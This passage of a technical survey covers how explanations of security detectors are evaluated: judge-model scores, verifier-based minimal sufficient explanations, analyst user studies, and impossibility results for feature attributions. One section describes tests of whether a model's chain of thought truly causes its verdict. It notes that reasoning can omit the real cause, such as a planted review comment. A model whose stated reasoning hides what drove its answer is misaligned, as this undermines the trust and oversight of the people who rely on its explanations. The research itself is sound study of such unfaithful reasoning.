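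*Malaika* compares reports with known behaviours and also uses a judge model to rate the reports' quality. Its reports had an F1 score of 69.4% for matching those behaviours, compared with 61.5% and 57.2% for two earlier systems. The three systems ranked in the same order on the judge's ratings.

But the judge's rating was a poor guide to one kind of error. Removing Malaika's access to a catalogue of known attack techniques lowered the rating only from 56.2 to 54.0, while in the 20-app audit it raised the number of reported techniques not documented for the malware family from 37 to 97. Evidently, a report can make many more doubtful claims and still get a similar overall rating, perhaps because the judge gave little weight to technique labels.

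The researchers also ran each system three times on the 20 apps and measured how much the reported techniques changed:

distance = 1 − (techniques in both runs) / (techniques in either run)

Malaika had the lowest average distance of the systems compared, at 0.39, so two runs had about 61% of their techniques in common on average. A reviewer who reads only one report would still miss a lot of variation between runs.

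### A true statement may not be the reason for the verdict

These evaluations mostly check whether an explanation is true of the program, not whether it gives the reason for the detector's verdict.

The difference is clearest when one model produces the verdict and another writes the explanation. In *What Malware Actually Does* (2026), a group of decision-tree classifiers produces the verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then receives the verdict, the confidence score and a summary of the program's behaviour, and writes a report that includes the three most suspicious indicators. Nothing in that input shows which behaviours affected the score, although the paper describes the reports as covering "the behavioral evidence that the ensemble classifier acted on". For the toy app, a language model given the same kind of input could describe the SMS messages and the listed address accurately, but its account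 of the rule would be a guess.

AsmRAG's explanations are closer to the computation, because the anchor is one of the functions that the detector flagged. But the detector classifies a program as malicious only when more than 15% of its functions look malicious, not counting common library code. If 30 out of 100 functions look malicious, removing the anchor won't change the verdict. An explanation of the anchor can therefore be correct and still leave out most of the reason for the verdict.

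A language model's verdict can contradict its explanation. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* gives an example from QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware. One function reads from an array without checking that the index is in range. GPT-5.4 identified the missing check when asked to describe the memory accesses, but when asked for a verdict from the code alone, it classified the function as not vulnerable.

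GPT-5.4's F1 score fell from 59.2% to 53.8% when it received its own explanations along with the code, although the reviewers had found nearly all of those explanations correct.

The paper's own detector does use the explanations, and its performance depends on whether they match the code. When the researchers shuffled the explanations among the training functions, so that each function came with another function's explanations, the F1 score fell to 66.8%, below that of the detector trained on code alone.

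### Testing whether stated reasoning caused the answer

When a language model gives the verdict itself, it may first write out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, describe several ways to test whether this reasoning is faithful:

- The tester adds a hint to the input and checks whether the model mentions it. A security version might add a comment saying that the code has passed review. If the comment changes the verdict but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning leaves out a cause.
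- The tester edits the reasoning or cuts it short, then checks whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need that part of the reasoning.
- The tester looks for signs in the model's internal activity that it had settled on an answer before it finished writing.

The first two tests measure only how the model responds to changes. Mohammad and colleagues prove that if two models respond identically to every change the tester makes, no such test can distinguish them, even if written reasoning causes the answer in one model and merely accompanies it in the other.

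For example, one model might always take its verdict from its written reasoning. Another might reach a verdict before it starts writing, and change it only when the text contradicts it. Editing the reasoning could change both models' verdicts in the same way, but without an edit, only the first model would take its verdict from what it wrote.

A model's internal activity can provide evidence that its responses don't. But a tool that classifies this activity has to learn from examples, and someone has to establish which examples contain faithful reasoning. Researchers therefore still infer the causal role of the reasoning rather than observe it directly.

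The tools are also unreliable in practice. Mohammad and colleagues tested existing tools and their own, SIFT, on 14,996 pieces of reasoning from eight families of models. Every existing tool became much less accurate on new tasks, models or languages. One that separated faithful from unfaithful reasoning fairly well in its original language did no better than chance in another. More than 80% of the instability came from random variation between runs, and combining four runs of an ordinary tool worked almost as well as SIFT. The tasks were mathematics and general reasoning, so the tools might do better or worse on security verdicts.

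### Do explanations improve analysts' decisions?

An explanation might help analysts even if nobody can establish that it is faithful. User studies can directly test whether it helps, but many measure opinions instead of decisions.

For *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners about four types of explanation. Between 14 and 16 of them thought each type would be helpful. But only three had used a tool that highlighted important features, so most were judging the idea rather than drawing on experience. Some worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack. The interviews are good evidence about what practitioners want, but they didn't test whether explanations led to better decisions.

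More recent interviews suggest that explanations can also create work. The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes 32 interviews with security professionals. They had fewer alerts to sort through, but they had to evaluate dense supporting information for each case. The researcher calls this "explanation load".

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, did measure decisions. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students classified simulated alerts with the help of AI recommendations. Each person handled four alerts with each type of explanation:

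| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time | Trust score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 54.2 |
| Short written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual (what would change the recommendation) | 78% | 21.2 s | 71.4 |
| Confidence display with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 s | 77.9 |

The explanation format clearly made a difference in this experiment, but everyone saw an explanation, so the results can't show how well people would have done with the recommendation alone. Written rationales were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Rajhans also doesn't report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect recommendations, so it's unclear whether the better formats helped people notice the AI's mistakes.

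*ContextBuddy* (2025) tested this more directly by choosing alerts so that the AI misclassified half of them. The study's weakness was that only one of its 13 participants had experience with intrusion detection systems.

Explanations can improve people's understanding without clearly improving their results. *REx86* (Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues, 2025) tested whether comments written by a language model help people understand compiled code. In a study of 43 people, the comments significantly improved understanding of individual lines. The share who solved the task rose from 31% to 53%, but a difference at least this large would occur about 19% of the time if the comments had no effect (p = 0.189). The comments may well have helped people solve the task, but the study was too small to be sure.

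The evidence that analysts like explanations is stronger than the evidence that explanations help them decide correctly. Giving people reasons why the AI might be wrong is a promising approach. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that, in earlier studies, these counter-explanations reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary supporting explanations.

### How to make human review stronger

Reviewers should judge explanations without knowing which system wrote them. If possible, they should also examine the program before they see the detector's verdict, which would reduce hindsight bias. Karbab's instructions to the judge model included several such precautions, which would work equally well for human reviewers.

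The sample should be random, include harmless programs and the detector's mistakes, and be large enough to find rare errors. If reviewers find no errors in 30 random explanations, the true error rate could still be about 10%. With 300 explanations, it could still be about 1%. Several explanations of the same function provide less evidence than the same number of explanations of different functions, because one difficult function can cause errors in all of its explanations.

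At least two people should rate each explanation independently, and researchers should report how well the raters agreed before discussing their ratings, separately for each system. Raw agreement and kappa are both useful, since either can be misleading when almost every rating is the same.

Including deliberately wrong explanations would show whether the reviewers can detect errors. A researcher could, for instance, swap the explanations of two apps from the same malware family. If reviewers accept 95% of the real explanations and only 10% of the swapped ones, their approval is evidence that an explanation fits the app. It would be very weak evidence if they accepted 80% of the swapped ones.

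Swapped explanations test only whether reviewers notice false statements about a program. To test whether reviewers can judge fidelity, the researcher would need explanations that are true of the program but irrelevant to the verdict. One example is that the toy app has a launcher icon, but reviewers might reject this explanation because it sounds harmless. A better control would pair a detector that ignores SMS messages with the explanation "this app sends SMS messages", which would be true and suspicious but unrelated to the verdict. Reviewers who see only the app and the explanation could not tell that the detector ignores SMS messages.

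## What can be proved about a single explanation?

A fidelity test tries only some of the possible changes to an input. A mathematical proof can cover every change within a stated region, even when there are too many to test individually. For example, a proof can show that certain features guarantee the verdict whatever values the other features take.

### Minimal sufficient and contrastive explanations

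Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, give formal definitions of two kinds of explanation. Let f(x) be the detector's verdict on the input x, and let R be the region that the proof has to cover, such as the set of all possible inputs. A set of features S is sufficient if fixing those features guarantees the verdict:

for every z in R: if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(z) = f(x)

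A minimal sufficient explanation is a sufficient set that loses its guarantee if any feature drops out. Yu and colleagues call it an abductive explanation. A contrastive explanation is a set Y whose features can flip the verdict when they change and all the others stay the same:

for some z in R: zᵢ = xᵢ for all i outside Y, and f(z) ≠ f(x)

It must also be minimal, so no smaller part of Y can flip the verdict.

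The toy app has two minimal sufficient explanations, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Flipping its verdict means breaking both pairs, so it has four contrastive explanations. Each of these shares a feature with each minimal sufficient explanation:

| Contrastive explanation | Shared with {1, 2} | Shared with {3, 4} |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | 1 | 3 |
| {1, 4} | 1 | 4 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 3 |
| {2, 4} | 2 | 4 |

For every detector, each sufficient set shares at least one feature with each contrastive set. If the two had no feature in common, changing the contrastive set would flip the verdict while the whole sufficient set stayed fixed, which contradicts the guarantee. The contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every minimal sufficient explanation, and vice versa, so the full list of one kind is enough to work out the other without running the detector again.

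A minimal sufficient explanation shows why the detector gave its verdict, and a contrastive explanation shows why it didn't give the other one. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores address the same two questions, but each is computed from only one altered input. Suppose the toy detector also cleared any app with a trusted signature, which the toy app lacks. The rationale {1, 2} would still have a perfect sufficiency score, because deleting features never adds a signature. But it would no longer guarantee the verdict, and a proof would also have to hold the signature absent.

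The definitions also work for harmless apps, which deletion tests handle badly. One such app has only the launcher icon. The toy detector would flag it only if it gained a complete pair, so its contrastive explanations are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Its minimal sufficient explanations are {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, because the absence of one feature from each pair guarantees that the detector won't flag the app.

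### Remove and verify

Trying every combination is easy with five yes/no features but impossible for most real detectors. A neural network verifier instead checks a whole region of inputs at once. Given a network, a region and an unwanted output, it either proves that no input in the region produces that output or finds one that does.

One basic technique is to calculate ranges instead of single values. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* with a tiny network that has three inputs. For the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so class 2 wins. To check whether the second and third inputs are sufficient, the verifier fixes them at 1 and lets the first vary between 0 and 1. One neuron adds twice the first input, twice the second and once the third, so its value is between 3 and 5. Calculating ranges like this through to the output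 gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. The ranges don't overlap, so class 2 always wins and the two inputs are sufficient.

If the calculated ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because they can be wider than the true ranges. An exact answer may then require splitting the region into many smaller pieces. The general problem is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

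The standard way to find a minimal sufficient explanation starts with all the features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the verdict still can't change, the feature drops out of the explanation. Otherwise it stays. For the toy app, taking the features in order, this gives:

| Feature to free | Features still fixed | Can the verdict change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
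| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | No | Drop 1 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | No | Drop 2 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | Yes, if 1 and 3 are absent | Keep 3 |
| 4 | 3, 5 | Yes, if 1 and 4 are absent | Keep 4 |
| 5 | 3, 4 | No | Drop 5 |

The result is {3, 4}. One pass is enough, because a feature that had to stay fixed still has to stay fixed after others are freed. Going through the features in reverse order gives {1, 2}. Both explanations are correct, but an analyst who sees only one won't know that the other exists.

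### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

An explanation from which no feature can be removed isn't necessarily the smallest. Suppose a detector adds up the contributions of four features, A to D, and an app scores 3 points above the threshold. Changing A can lower the score by at most 0.4 points, B by 1, C by 1.2 and D by 2.5. If the procedure tries removing D and A first, it can remove both, because changing them together lowers the score by at most 2.9. It then has to keep B and C, so it returns {B, C}. But {D} alone is also sufficient, because changing the other three can lower the score by only 2.6.

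Researchers call {B, C} subset-minimal and {D} cardinally minimal. For a detector with 135 features, such as Mimicus+, the remove-and-verify procedure finds a subset-minimal explanation with 135 calls to the verifier. Checking every possible set of features would take about 4 × 10⁴⁰ calls.

Better search methods can't avoid this difficulty in general. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, cite a 2020 proof by Barceló and colleagues that finding the smallest sufficient explanation of a general neural network is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. Σ₂ᴾ contains questions with two layers, such as whether there is a set of at most k features such that the verdict stays the same for every setting of the other features. A verifier checks only the "for every" part, for one set at a time, and that part is already hard. Under standard assumptions about complexity, no method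 can always find the smallest set with a number of verifier calls polynomial in the size of the problem.

### Verifying a smaller network first

Even a subset-minimal explanation can take hours to compute. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds up the work with a technique called abstraction and refinement:

1. The algorithm merges neurons that behave alike, which leaves about 10% of the original number. The small network outputs ranges that always contain the original network's scores.
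2. It tries to free a feature. If the verifier proves that the small network's verdict can't change, the original network's verdict can't change either, so the feature drops out.
3. If the proof fails, the algorithm runs the original network on the counterexample. If this changes the original verdict as well, the feature has to stay.
4. If it doesn't, the small network was too crude. The algorithm splits some merged neurons again, adding another 10% of the original number, and repeats the check.

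The result is the same explanation that the standard procedure would find, given enough time. Bassan and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets, averaging the times over 100 images. The radius in the table is the furthest that the value of each free pixel may move from its original value:

| Data | Network | Radius | Standard procedure | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Seven layers of 200 neurons and an output layer | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s |
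| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Two convolutional layers, then layers of 128, 64 and 10 neurons | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Two convolutional layers, then layers of 128 and 43 neurons | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

The savings are large, but explaining one traffic sign still took almost three hours, and these networks are tiny by current standards. Anchor and SIS, also tested in the study, look for nearly sufficient sets by sampling. Anchor needed about half a second per digit, but only 25% of its explanations were sufficient, compared with 22% for SIS. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 3% for Anchor and 0% for SIS.

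### Networks built to make proofs easier

The example with features A to D has an easy solution because the detector adds up separate contributions. Freeing the features in order, from the smallest possible fall to the largest, always leaves the smallest explanation. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use this idea for networks that give every feature its own small network and add up the outputs:

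F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A verifier narrows down how far each small network's feature can lower the total, until the features can be ranked. A binary search through the ranking then finds how many features have to stay fixed. With 23 features, the search takes about five checks of the whole model instead of 23.

Each feature's network had hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons. The comparison below is with the remove-and-verify procedure, which tried the features with the least influence first:

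| Data | Features | Radius | Average size: new method | Average size: remove and verify | Time: new method | Time: remove and verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 16.3 | 36 s | 637 s |
| CREDIT | 20 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 133 s | 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 23 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 9.5 | 318 s | 250 s |

The Breast Cancer comparison is less clear than it looks because the older procedure probably reached the 600-second time limit on many inputs before it had finished shrinking the explanation. On the HELOC credit data, the new method was slower but found much smaller explanations.

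Replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per feature cut the time to between five and seven seconds. But only 31% of the resulting explanations on CREDIT and 25% on HELOC were provably sufficient, because a narrow dip in a curve can lie between two samples. So even this very simple kind of network needs a verifier to guarantee that an explanation is sufficient.

Purely additive models can't represent the toy detector, in which features matter in pairs. Adding terms for combinations of features solves this. For example, a model could flag an app whenever the following sum is at least 0, where each bracket equals 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise:

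−0.5 + [1 and 2] + [3 and 4]

Refaeli and colleagues prove that such terms can restore the full difficulty of finding the smallest explanation, which is Σ₂ᴾ-hard even if no term combines more than some fixed number of features. The problem becomes manageable when the features form small groups that don't interact with each other, as {1, 2} and {3, 4} do here. The algorithm then treats each group as a single unit.

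With a radius of 0.1, this method found smaller explanations on average than remove-and-verify on all nine datasets in the study. On HELOC, its explanations contained 21% of the features and took 710 seconds, while the two versions of remove-and-verify needed 55% and 62% of the features and about 3,000 seconds or more. It was slower on California Housing, taking 50 seconds instead of 10. It also had much more trouble finishing when terms combined four features and groups contained up to six.

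For models whose features don't form small groups, Refaeli and colleagues use a stricter test in which a shared feature can take a different value in each term. Suppose feature 2 appears in two terms and is the only free feature. The terms contribute −2 and 3 when it is absent, and 3 and −2 when it is present. The sum is 1 either way, so the fixed features are sufficient. But the set fails the stricter test, which also allows the impossible case where feature 2 is absent in the first term and present in the second, giving a sum of −4. Every set that passes is sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary. In the experiments, this approach produced the smallest explanations on average for only four of the nine datasets.

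### What a guarantee covers

The size of an explanation depends heavily on the size of the region its guarantee covers. In one experiment on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the average explanation grew from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. A wider guarantee is more useful, but the larger explanation is harder to read.

A guarantee can be correct but almost useless if it covers only a very small region. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest change in brightness that an ordinary image file can store is about 0.004. The radius of 0.001 for CIFAR-10 is smaller than that, so the region contains no other image that such a file could store.

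A pixel outside the explanation may also matter a great deal. In some of the traffic-sign examples, the red circle around the sign could drop out of the explanation early. This shows that slight changes to the circle can't alter the network's classification, but removing it completely might well do so.

For yes/no features, a radius below 1 on each feature allows no change, so even the empty set would count as sufficient. A proof about Drebin+ would need a different region, such as all combinations of features or all apps that differ in at most ten features. Refaeli and colleagues have a version of their algorithm for data that mixes numbers and categories.

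Some guarantees cover removing features but not adding them. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, explain a graph model whose scores are weighted sums of the features of nearby nodes. They can calculate the worst case directly by switching off every free feature that supports the verdict and keeping every one that counts against it. This makes the proof very fast, but features that were absent from the start stay absent, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who adds harmless-looking features to a program.

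The guarantee usually applies to the verdict, not the score. In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) point out that one explanation can cover both inputs the model classifies with high confidence and inputs near its decision threshold. An app might score 0.95 while its explanation guarantees only a score above 0.5. For models that combine many decision trees, they calculate the lowest confidence an explanation allows and let the user set a higher minimum. Requiring a higher minimum made the explanations only modestly longer.

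Like most fidelity tests, these proofs treat the detector as a function from inputs to verdicts, so they don't show how it works inside. They also don't show how people will use an explanation. An analyst who sees only {1, 2} may conclude that the toy app would pass without its SMS code, although {3, 4} would still trigger the alarm.

### Probabilistic guarantees

One way to get shorter explanations is to accept a few exceptions. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, require only that the verdict stays the same with at least some probability δ when the other features take random values:

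P( f(z) = f(x), given that zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S ) ≥ δ

In one of their decision trees, fixing the values of two features guarantees the class. Fixing only one of them preserves the class for 15 of the 16 combinations of the other features' values, or 93.75%, so a user who accepts δ = 0.93 gets an explanation half as long.

Izza and colleagues assume that features are independent and that all their values are equally likely. For the toy app, each feature outside the explanation is then present half the time. If feature 1 is fixed, the app is malicious whenever feature 2 is present (probability 0.5), or when 2 is absent but 3 and 4 are both present (0.125), which gives 0.625. But a real app has only a few of the thousands of features in Drebin+, so the last column shows the result if each free feature is present only 5% of the time:

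| Fixed features | Free features present 50% of the time | Free features present 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4375 | 0.005 |
| {1} | 0.625 | 0.05 |
| {1, 3} | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |

With δ = 0.6 and the 50% assumption, {1} is a valid explanation. With δ = 0.7, {1, 3} is as valid as {1, 2}, although it doesn't contain either complete reason. Under the 5% assumption, both {1} and {1, 3} are nearly worthless. Only the absolute guarantee for {1, 2} doesn't depend on how common the features are.

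Probabilities also complicate the search, because fixing another feature can lower the probability of keeping the verdict. Consider an app that has features 1 and 2 but lacks 3 and 4. Fixing feature 1 alone keeps the verdict with probability 0.625. If the absence of feature 3 is fixed too, features 3 and 4 can never both be present, and the probability falls to 0.5. A search that frees one feature at a time may therefore stop at a set that contains a smaller valid explanation, though Izza and colleagues rarely saw this in their experiments.

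Calculating the probability exactly is generally even harder than an ordinary proof, because it requires counting the combinations that preserve the verdict instead of searching for a single exception. Izza and colleagues show that the counting is practical for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and some other simple models. For large neural networks, sampling can estimate the probability but can't prove it.

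### Background constraints

A proof that covers every combination of features includes combinations that never occur, much as deletion tests create programs that no one would write. Covering these can make explanations longer than necessary. Yu and colleagues therefore add background constraints, so that the proof covers only inputs that satisfy them.

Suppose apps never load code at run time without also contacting a listed address, so feature 3 always comes with feature 4. Fixing feature 3 then guarantees that feature 4 is also present, which completes the second pair, so {3} alone is sufficient. If feature 4 also never occurs without feature 3, the two can only change together, and the two-feature contrastive explanations grow to {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. Yu and colleagues prove that, in general, constraints can shorten minimal sufficient explanations, while contrastive explanations can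 only stay the same length or grow.

They automatically extracted their constraints as if-then rules that held throughout the training data. On Adult, a dataset for predicting people's income, adding these constraints reduced the average size of the shortest sufficient explanation for a small neural network from 7.5 features to 3.0, and increased that of the shortest contrastive explanation from 1.4 to 2.2.

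Yu and colleagues found roughly 2,000 rules per dataset, and the rules were about 99% accurate on new data. But if each of 2,000 rules fails for 1% of inputs, an input violates 20 of them on average. A single explanation usually depends on far fewer rules, and their method can list those rules for a person to check.

If a constraint is false, the guarantee no longer holds. An app that loads code at run time, contacts no listed address and lacks features 1 and 2 would score 0.05, although the proof for {3} guaranteed a malicious verdict. This matters a great deal in security because an attacker can write a program to break a pattern in the training data. Constraints that the operating system enforces would be much safer. For example, an Android app normally can't send SMS messages directly without permission, whoever wrote it.

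Even true constraints can produce misleading explanations. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that a feature the classifier never uses can count as sufficient. If every app with a launcher icon also sent SMS messages and read the phone's identity, the icon alone, {5}, would guarantee a malicious verdict, even though the toy detector ignores it. The guarantee would be correct, but the explanation would not show which features the detector used.

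There can also be a great many such explanations. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that looks at a single feature, which is present exactly when enough of the others are. With 21 features, the 20 that the classifier ignores can form 184,756 minimal sufficient explanations. Cooper and Amgoud therefore discard an explanation if another one covers all the same permitted inputs and more. In the launcher-icon example, {1, 2} covers every app that {5} covers, as well as apps without an icon, so {5} is discarded. This rule makes explanations much harder to compute.

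### Certified attributions and security detectors

Proofs can also concern the numbers in an attribution. A stability certificate would guarantee that an attribution, or its list of top features, stays nearly the same for every input within some radius of the original. Refaeli and colleagues cite two studies. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes provable bounds on the exact Shapley values of neural networks. *Pixel-Level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies explanations of images, using a general technique that combines results over many noisy copies of an input to limit the effect of a small change.

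A bound on Shapley values would show that SHAP's estimate is close to the true value. A stability certificate can't show that an attribution is faithful, since an explainer that gave every app the same attribution would be perfectly stable. A faithful attribution may also be too unstable to certify. For example, the toy app's Shapley values change sharply when it loses feature 4.

The main experiments in the three studies of neural networks used images and tabular data on subjects such as credit, medicine and housing, but no security data. Of the detectors that Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt, Mimicus+ looks easiest to start with, because it is a small network with relatively few features. DAMD would be far harder, because an app with 500,000 instructions would need up to 500,000 calls to the verifier. At one second per call, that many calls would take almost six days, and the explanation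 could still be thousands of instructions long.

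## What would a proven evaluation of explainers require?

A proof about one explanation doesn't show that a test of explainers works. For that, someone has to prove something about the test itself: that it passes explanations whose claims about the detector are true and fails the rest. Such a proof would need:

- a formal claim, which states what an explanation asserts about the detector precisely enough to be true or false;
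- a stated class of detectors and inputs, because few tests work for all of them;
- a proof that, within this class, faithful explanations pass the test and unfaithful ones fail it;
- an error bound, if the test relies on samples;
- an argument that the criteria cover everything the intended use depends on.

### A small test with a proof

A version of the sufficiency test is provably valid for one simple class of detectors. Suppose a detector has only yes/no features, and adding a feature to an app never lowers its score. The toy detector belongs to this class. The claim is that the features in a set S guarantee a malicious verdict, whatever other features an app has. The tester deletes every feature outside S and runs the detector once:

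- If the verdict is still malicious, the claim is true. Every other app with the features in S can be built by adding features to the altered app, which never lowers the score.
- If the verdict changes, the claim is false, because the altered app is a counterexample.

The test uses no samples, so it has no sampling error. It passes {1, 2} and {3, 4} and fails {1, 3} and {5}. The altered app doesn't have to resemble a real one, because the claim covers every combination of features.

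The proof doesn't apply if adding a feature can lower the score, as in the earlier variant of the toy detector that clears any app with a trusted signature. This can happen in most neural networks, but developers can prevent it, for example by allowing only positive weights and activation functions that never decrease. No feature could then count as evidence that an app is harmless, which might make the detector less accurate.

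The test also doesn't show which features to remove to stop a false alarm, so it covers only some uses. A list of all five features would pass it, so the tester would need a separate check that no feature can be dropped from the list.

### Features that help without being informative

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that most explainers lack a formal claim. Researchers typically design an algorithm first and then look for uses for it, so the algorithm defines the problem it solves. For example, the paper that introduced LIME didn't define which features LIME should highlight.

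Their main evidence is that popular explainers assign importance to suppressor variables. A suppressor is a feature unrelated to the target (what the model is supposed to predict) that helps the model remove noise from another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a two-feature example that translates easily to security.

Suppose a detector looks for stolen data leaving a server. Feature x₁ is the amount of data the server sends in an hour, and x₂ is the amount of that data that is ordinary backups. The detector's score is x₁ − x₂, the amount of data sent that isn't backups. Backups are equally large on infected and clean servers, so x₂ alone gives no information about an intrusion.

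If the server sends 60 megabytes, including 50 of backups, the score is 10. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients assigns attributions of 60 to x₁ and −50 to x₂. An analyst might wrongly conclude that large backups are a sign of a clean server.

Haufe and colleagues propose that an explainer should have the statistical association property, meaning that it gives importance to a feature only if that feature is statistically associated with the target. They list many methods that lack this property, including gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. Deletion tests can't detect the failure when the feature is a suppressor, which improves the model's predictions without itself being associated with the target. Removing a suppressor makes the model less accurate, so an explainer that gives it importance looks faithful.

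The obvious reply is that the detector really does use x₂. Fidelity concerns what the detector computed, and the detector subtracted 50. But whether the score "depends on" the backups has two reasonable answers:

| Change | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| The tester deletes x₂ from the input | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| The server makes 30 more megabytes of backups | 90 | 80 | 10 |

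Changing the input shows that the detector uses x₂, but a real-world change in the size of the backups doesn't affect the score, because x₁ changes too. The attribution of −50 doesn't indicate whether it measures the detector's use of x₂ or the real-world effect of backup size.

*Feature salience* (2026) makes a related point about image models that use a watermark only to remove noise. These models won't necessarily do worse on images without the watermark, so "correcting" them could reduce their performance for no reason. Attributions alone can't distinguish them from models that have learned the watermark as a shortcut.

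The statistical association property is also too strict for some purposes. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that variables can provide information together that none of them provides alone. Suppose a file is malicious exactly when its name and its contents indicate different file types. If there are only two types, equally common in names and in contents, and the name varies independently of the contents, neither feature alone is associated with malware. Together they determine whether the file is malicious, but an explainer that credited either of them would violate the property.

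This dispute arises because an attribution doesn't come with a definite claim, so the objections don't weaken the case for formalization. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the mathematical assumptions behind an attribution, such as its baseline and the distribution of altered inputs. Reporting these assumptions would make the claim clearer, but wouldn't show that it is the right claim for the user.

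### What complete and linear attributions can't settle

Some conclusions that people draw from attributions are provably unreliable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A complete method satisfies the completeness axiom. A method is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

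A detector with one feature shows the problem. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0:

| Detector | Score at 0 | Score at 0.9 | Score at 1 | Score at 1.1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The completeness axiom requires the attribution to be 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 for all three. But a small increase in the feature raises A's score, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. The attribution correctly describes the difference from the baseline, but it can't show how the score changes near the input.

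The general theorem concerns a user who has only the attribution and wants to decide between two possible behaviours near the input, such as a rising and a falling score. It holds under these conditions:

- The feature is continuous. The proof also extends to features with more than a few distinct values.
- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The possible models include ones that combine either behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

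Under these conditions, every way of deciding from the attribution satisfies:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the lowest probability of deciding correctly across models with one behaviour, and specificity is the lowest across models with the other. A coin flip's sensitivity and specificity also add up to 1, so using the attribution is not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

Real models might avoid the theorem's worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much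 better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

The theorem doesn't cover yes/no features, so it doesn't apply to Drebin+ or the toy detector. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can mislead for detectors with such features too. For any number of yes/no features, three or more, a feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient explanation can get a non-zero value, and a feature that belongs to one can get zero.

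For example, an app with features 1, 2 and 4 but not 3 has only one minimal sufficient explanation, {1, 2}. If the baseline averages over all combinations of features, feature 4 still gets a Shapley value of about 0.06 (0.90 × 13/192, where 0.90 is the gap between the detector's two scores), because contacting a listed address makes a malicious verdict more likely when feature 3 is unknown. If the baseline is an empty app, feature 4 gets 0.

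*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In more than 99% of them, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero Shapley value for some input. The most serious error, an irrelevant feature with the largest value, occurred in only 1.9%. These results count as errors only if the user takes a Shapley value to show whether a feature belongs to a minimal sufficient explanation, which Shapley values are not defined to measure.

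### Narrower questions and more queries

The impossibility theorem still leaves ways to test whether the score is sensitive to a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient shows this reliably in a sufficiently small neighbourhood. For larger neighbourhoods, the tester can query the detector directly instead of using the attribution.

Suppose the tester wants to know whether changing one feature by up to r ever changes the score by at least c, or never changes it at all. The tester tries n random values and reports any change. This never raises a false alarm, and if the score can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, the test has:

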